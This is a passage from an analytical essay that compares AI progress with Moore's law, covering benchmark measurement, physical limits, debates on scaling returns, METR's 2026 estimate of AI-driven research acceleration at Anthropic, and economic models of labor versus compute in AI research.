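Even the way researchers express a score can change the answer. Costa compared the scores of six systems on the MMLU exam and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a gain of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. When he converted the scores to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which allows for the ceiling at 100 percent, the slope was 0.98, as if MMLU-Pro were simply harder by a constant amount. With only six or seven systems, however, he could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent difference would have taken 23 to 31 systems.

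The audit covers a selected set of systems, and AI companies have private data that could fill some of the gaps, but outside forecasters have only the public record. The lack of a fixed unit makes a change of pace harder to detect, because a new set of tasks can hide a slowdown or make progress appear to speed up. It doesn't make AI progress more or less likely to continue.

### Distance to the limit

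Chip engineers could have calculated in 1971 how much further the features on a chip could shrink. Intel's first microprocessor, introduced that year, had features about 10 microns wide, and neighboring atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nanometers apart. Features could therefore shrink by a factor of about 42,000 at most. If each generation is 1.4 times smaller than the last and arrives every two years, that allows about 31 generations over 62 years, so shrinking would have to end by the early 2030s.

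Leakage and cost became serious obstacles well before then, so the calculation gives only the latest possible date. It still showed that physics allowed decades of progress. Lithography experts had predicted limits for the 1980s based on lenses and wavelengths, not the size of atoms.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. The nearest equivalent is a fuller version of the scaling law,

L = E + a × C^(−b)

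where L is again the model's error and C its training compute, and the new term E is the error that would remain however much compute developers used, because no one can predict text perfectly. Researchers can estimate E, but it does not tell them what a model with an error close to E could do. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics clearly permits human-level intelligence on a small power budget. Whether present methods can reach it, and how far they could go beyond it, remain open questions. A skeptic therefore can't show that a limit is close, and an optimist can't show, as the engineer of 1971 could have, that it is far away.

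Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, argues in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" that the returns to making models larger are fading and that compute predicts performance much less reliably than people assume. Small models now often do better than much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model more than twenty times its size. Hooker expects more progress from other sources, such as better data and letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

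The size comparison exaggerates her case somewhat, because Meta trained its small model on much more text. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens in the training text. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, while the Llama model had 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, Falcon was about twenty times as large but took only about five times as much compute to train, which is still an impressive reduction within a year.

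But the saving shows that methods improved, which doesn't mean that scale stopped helping. Testing whether returns to scale are fading requires comparing a small and a large model trained with the same methods, and the larger one usually performs better. A company that learns to get the same result from a fifth of the compute can also apply the new method to a run of the old size. Leading developers have done this, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling is dying. Hooker's argument is stronger as a warning about forecasts based only on compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which involved a change of method as well as of scale.

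Hooker had earlier argued in "The Hardware Lottery" that an idea in AI often succeeds because it suits the hardware that happens to be available. If so, today's methods may owe their success partly to graphics chips, and switching to better methods could be expensive. Chipmakers faced a similar problem when they had to give up familiar lenses and materials, but they usually knew in advance what the replacement would be.

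### Research by machine

Chipmakers used computers to design chips, so AI is not the first technology that helps to improve itself. In the early 1970s, engineers still drew much of a chip's layout by hand. Later they wrote programs to place and connect the transistors, and each generation of computers helped them design the next. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for any team to lay out without such programs.

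Yet this feedback did not speed up Moore's law. The number of researchers grew 18-fold and their computers improved enormously, so the problems must have become harder even faster than Bloom and colleagues' figure suggests. A feedback loop may therefore only offset the growing difficulty of the work, without accelerating progress.

AI might escape this pattern because it can take over more of the work. A layout program arranges a circuit that an engineer has specified, but an AI agent can write an experiment, run it and suggest what to try next. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Anthropic's models were leading about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision by August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year.

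The best evidence on whether this makes AI progress faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, they estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

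Much of the acceleration appears in models that Anthropic has not released. The company's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, put the acceleration at a factor of 1.7. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that guess from the public version of the report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. According to Xataka, the missing parts include how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

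METR has less reason to exaggerate than Anthropic, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's statements were at first more cautious than METR's. In August the company said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is its threshold for stricter security. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in its filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold for stricter security. It may want its progress to look fast before it sells shares, but this admission also commits it to expensive precautions.

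The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Without that jump, he estimates, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were the main part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but it leaves readers with no way to choose between 1.4 and 1.9. Ord's reading also counts against Hooker's claim that returns to scale have faded, since a larger run would then be unlikely to cause a jump.

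METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work, and that Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025. Hanson adds that the jump could reflect developers tuning models to the tests or moving compute into reinforcement learning. But METR may have understated the acceleration if AI is taking over more of the research every month.

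### Labor or spending

If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its training methods. Suppose better methods used to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

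Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much labor. Cotra considers speed-ups of two- to threefold to allow for some uncertainty in METR's result, and these require four to nine times as much labor. She then raises her estimate of the labor required to about tenfold, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

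Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest model made them about 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, so the agreement is only weak support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributes eight times as many lines of code per day, but notes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

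The economist Karthik Tadepalli questions the assumption that experiment compute stayed the same. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also use a great deal of compute for experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. His main example uses a formula much like Cotra's:

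software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labor alone must increase 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress, since 2^(1/0.55) is 3.5. If the company doubles both labor and experiment compute, the rate also doubles, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's direct share is below half.

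He does not dispute the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, he checked METR's result against public data, expecting to find fault with it, and came away convinced. His disagreement with METR is partly about how to divide the credit between AI labor and compute, since he argues that the company buys the extra compute in response to what AI has made possible. The division matters a great deal for forecasts, though, because AI labor can become cheaper as models improve, while experiment compute requires money and power and so faces the same limits as training.

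How much those limits would slow research depends on whether AI labor can substitute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, ten times as much labor with no extra compute speeds up software progress about 3.5-fold (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5). If labor and compute are strict complements, like drivers and trucks, the extra labor achieves almost nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data from leading AI companies. One version of the analysis found that the two were good substitutes. Another, which accounted for the greater compute needed for experiments on the newest models, found that they were complements.

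METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the study and it is not confident. This fits the example above, in which limits on money and power were at least three years away. Feedback therefore makes AI progress more likely to continue over the next year or two, and perhaps to speed up. After that, AI researchers, like chip designers, may have much better tools but face much harder problems. Cotra notes that the benefit from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, because each improvement in methods takes more work to find than the last.
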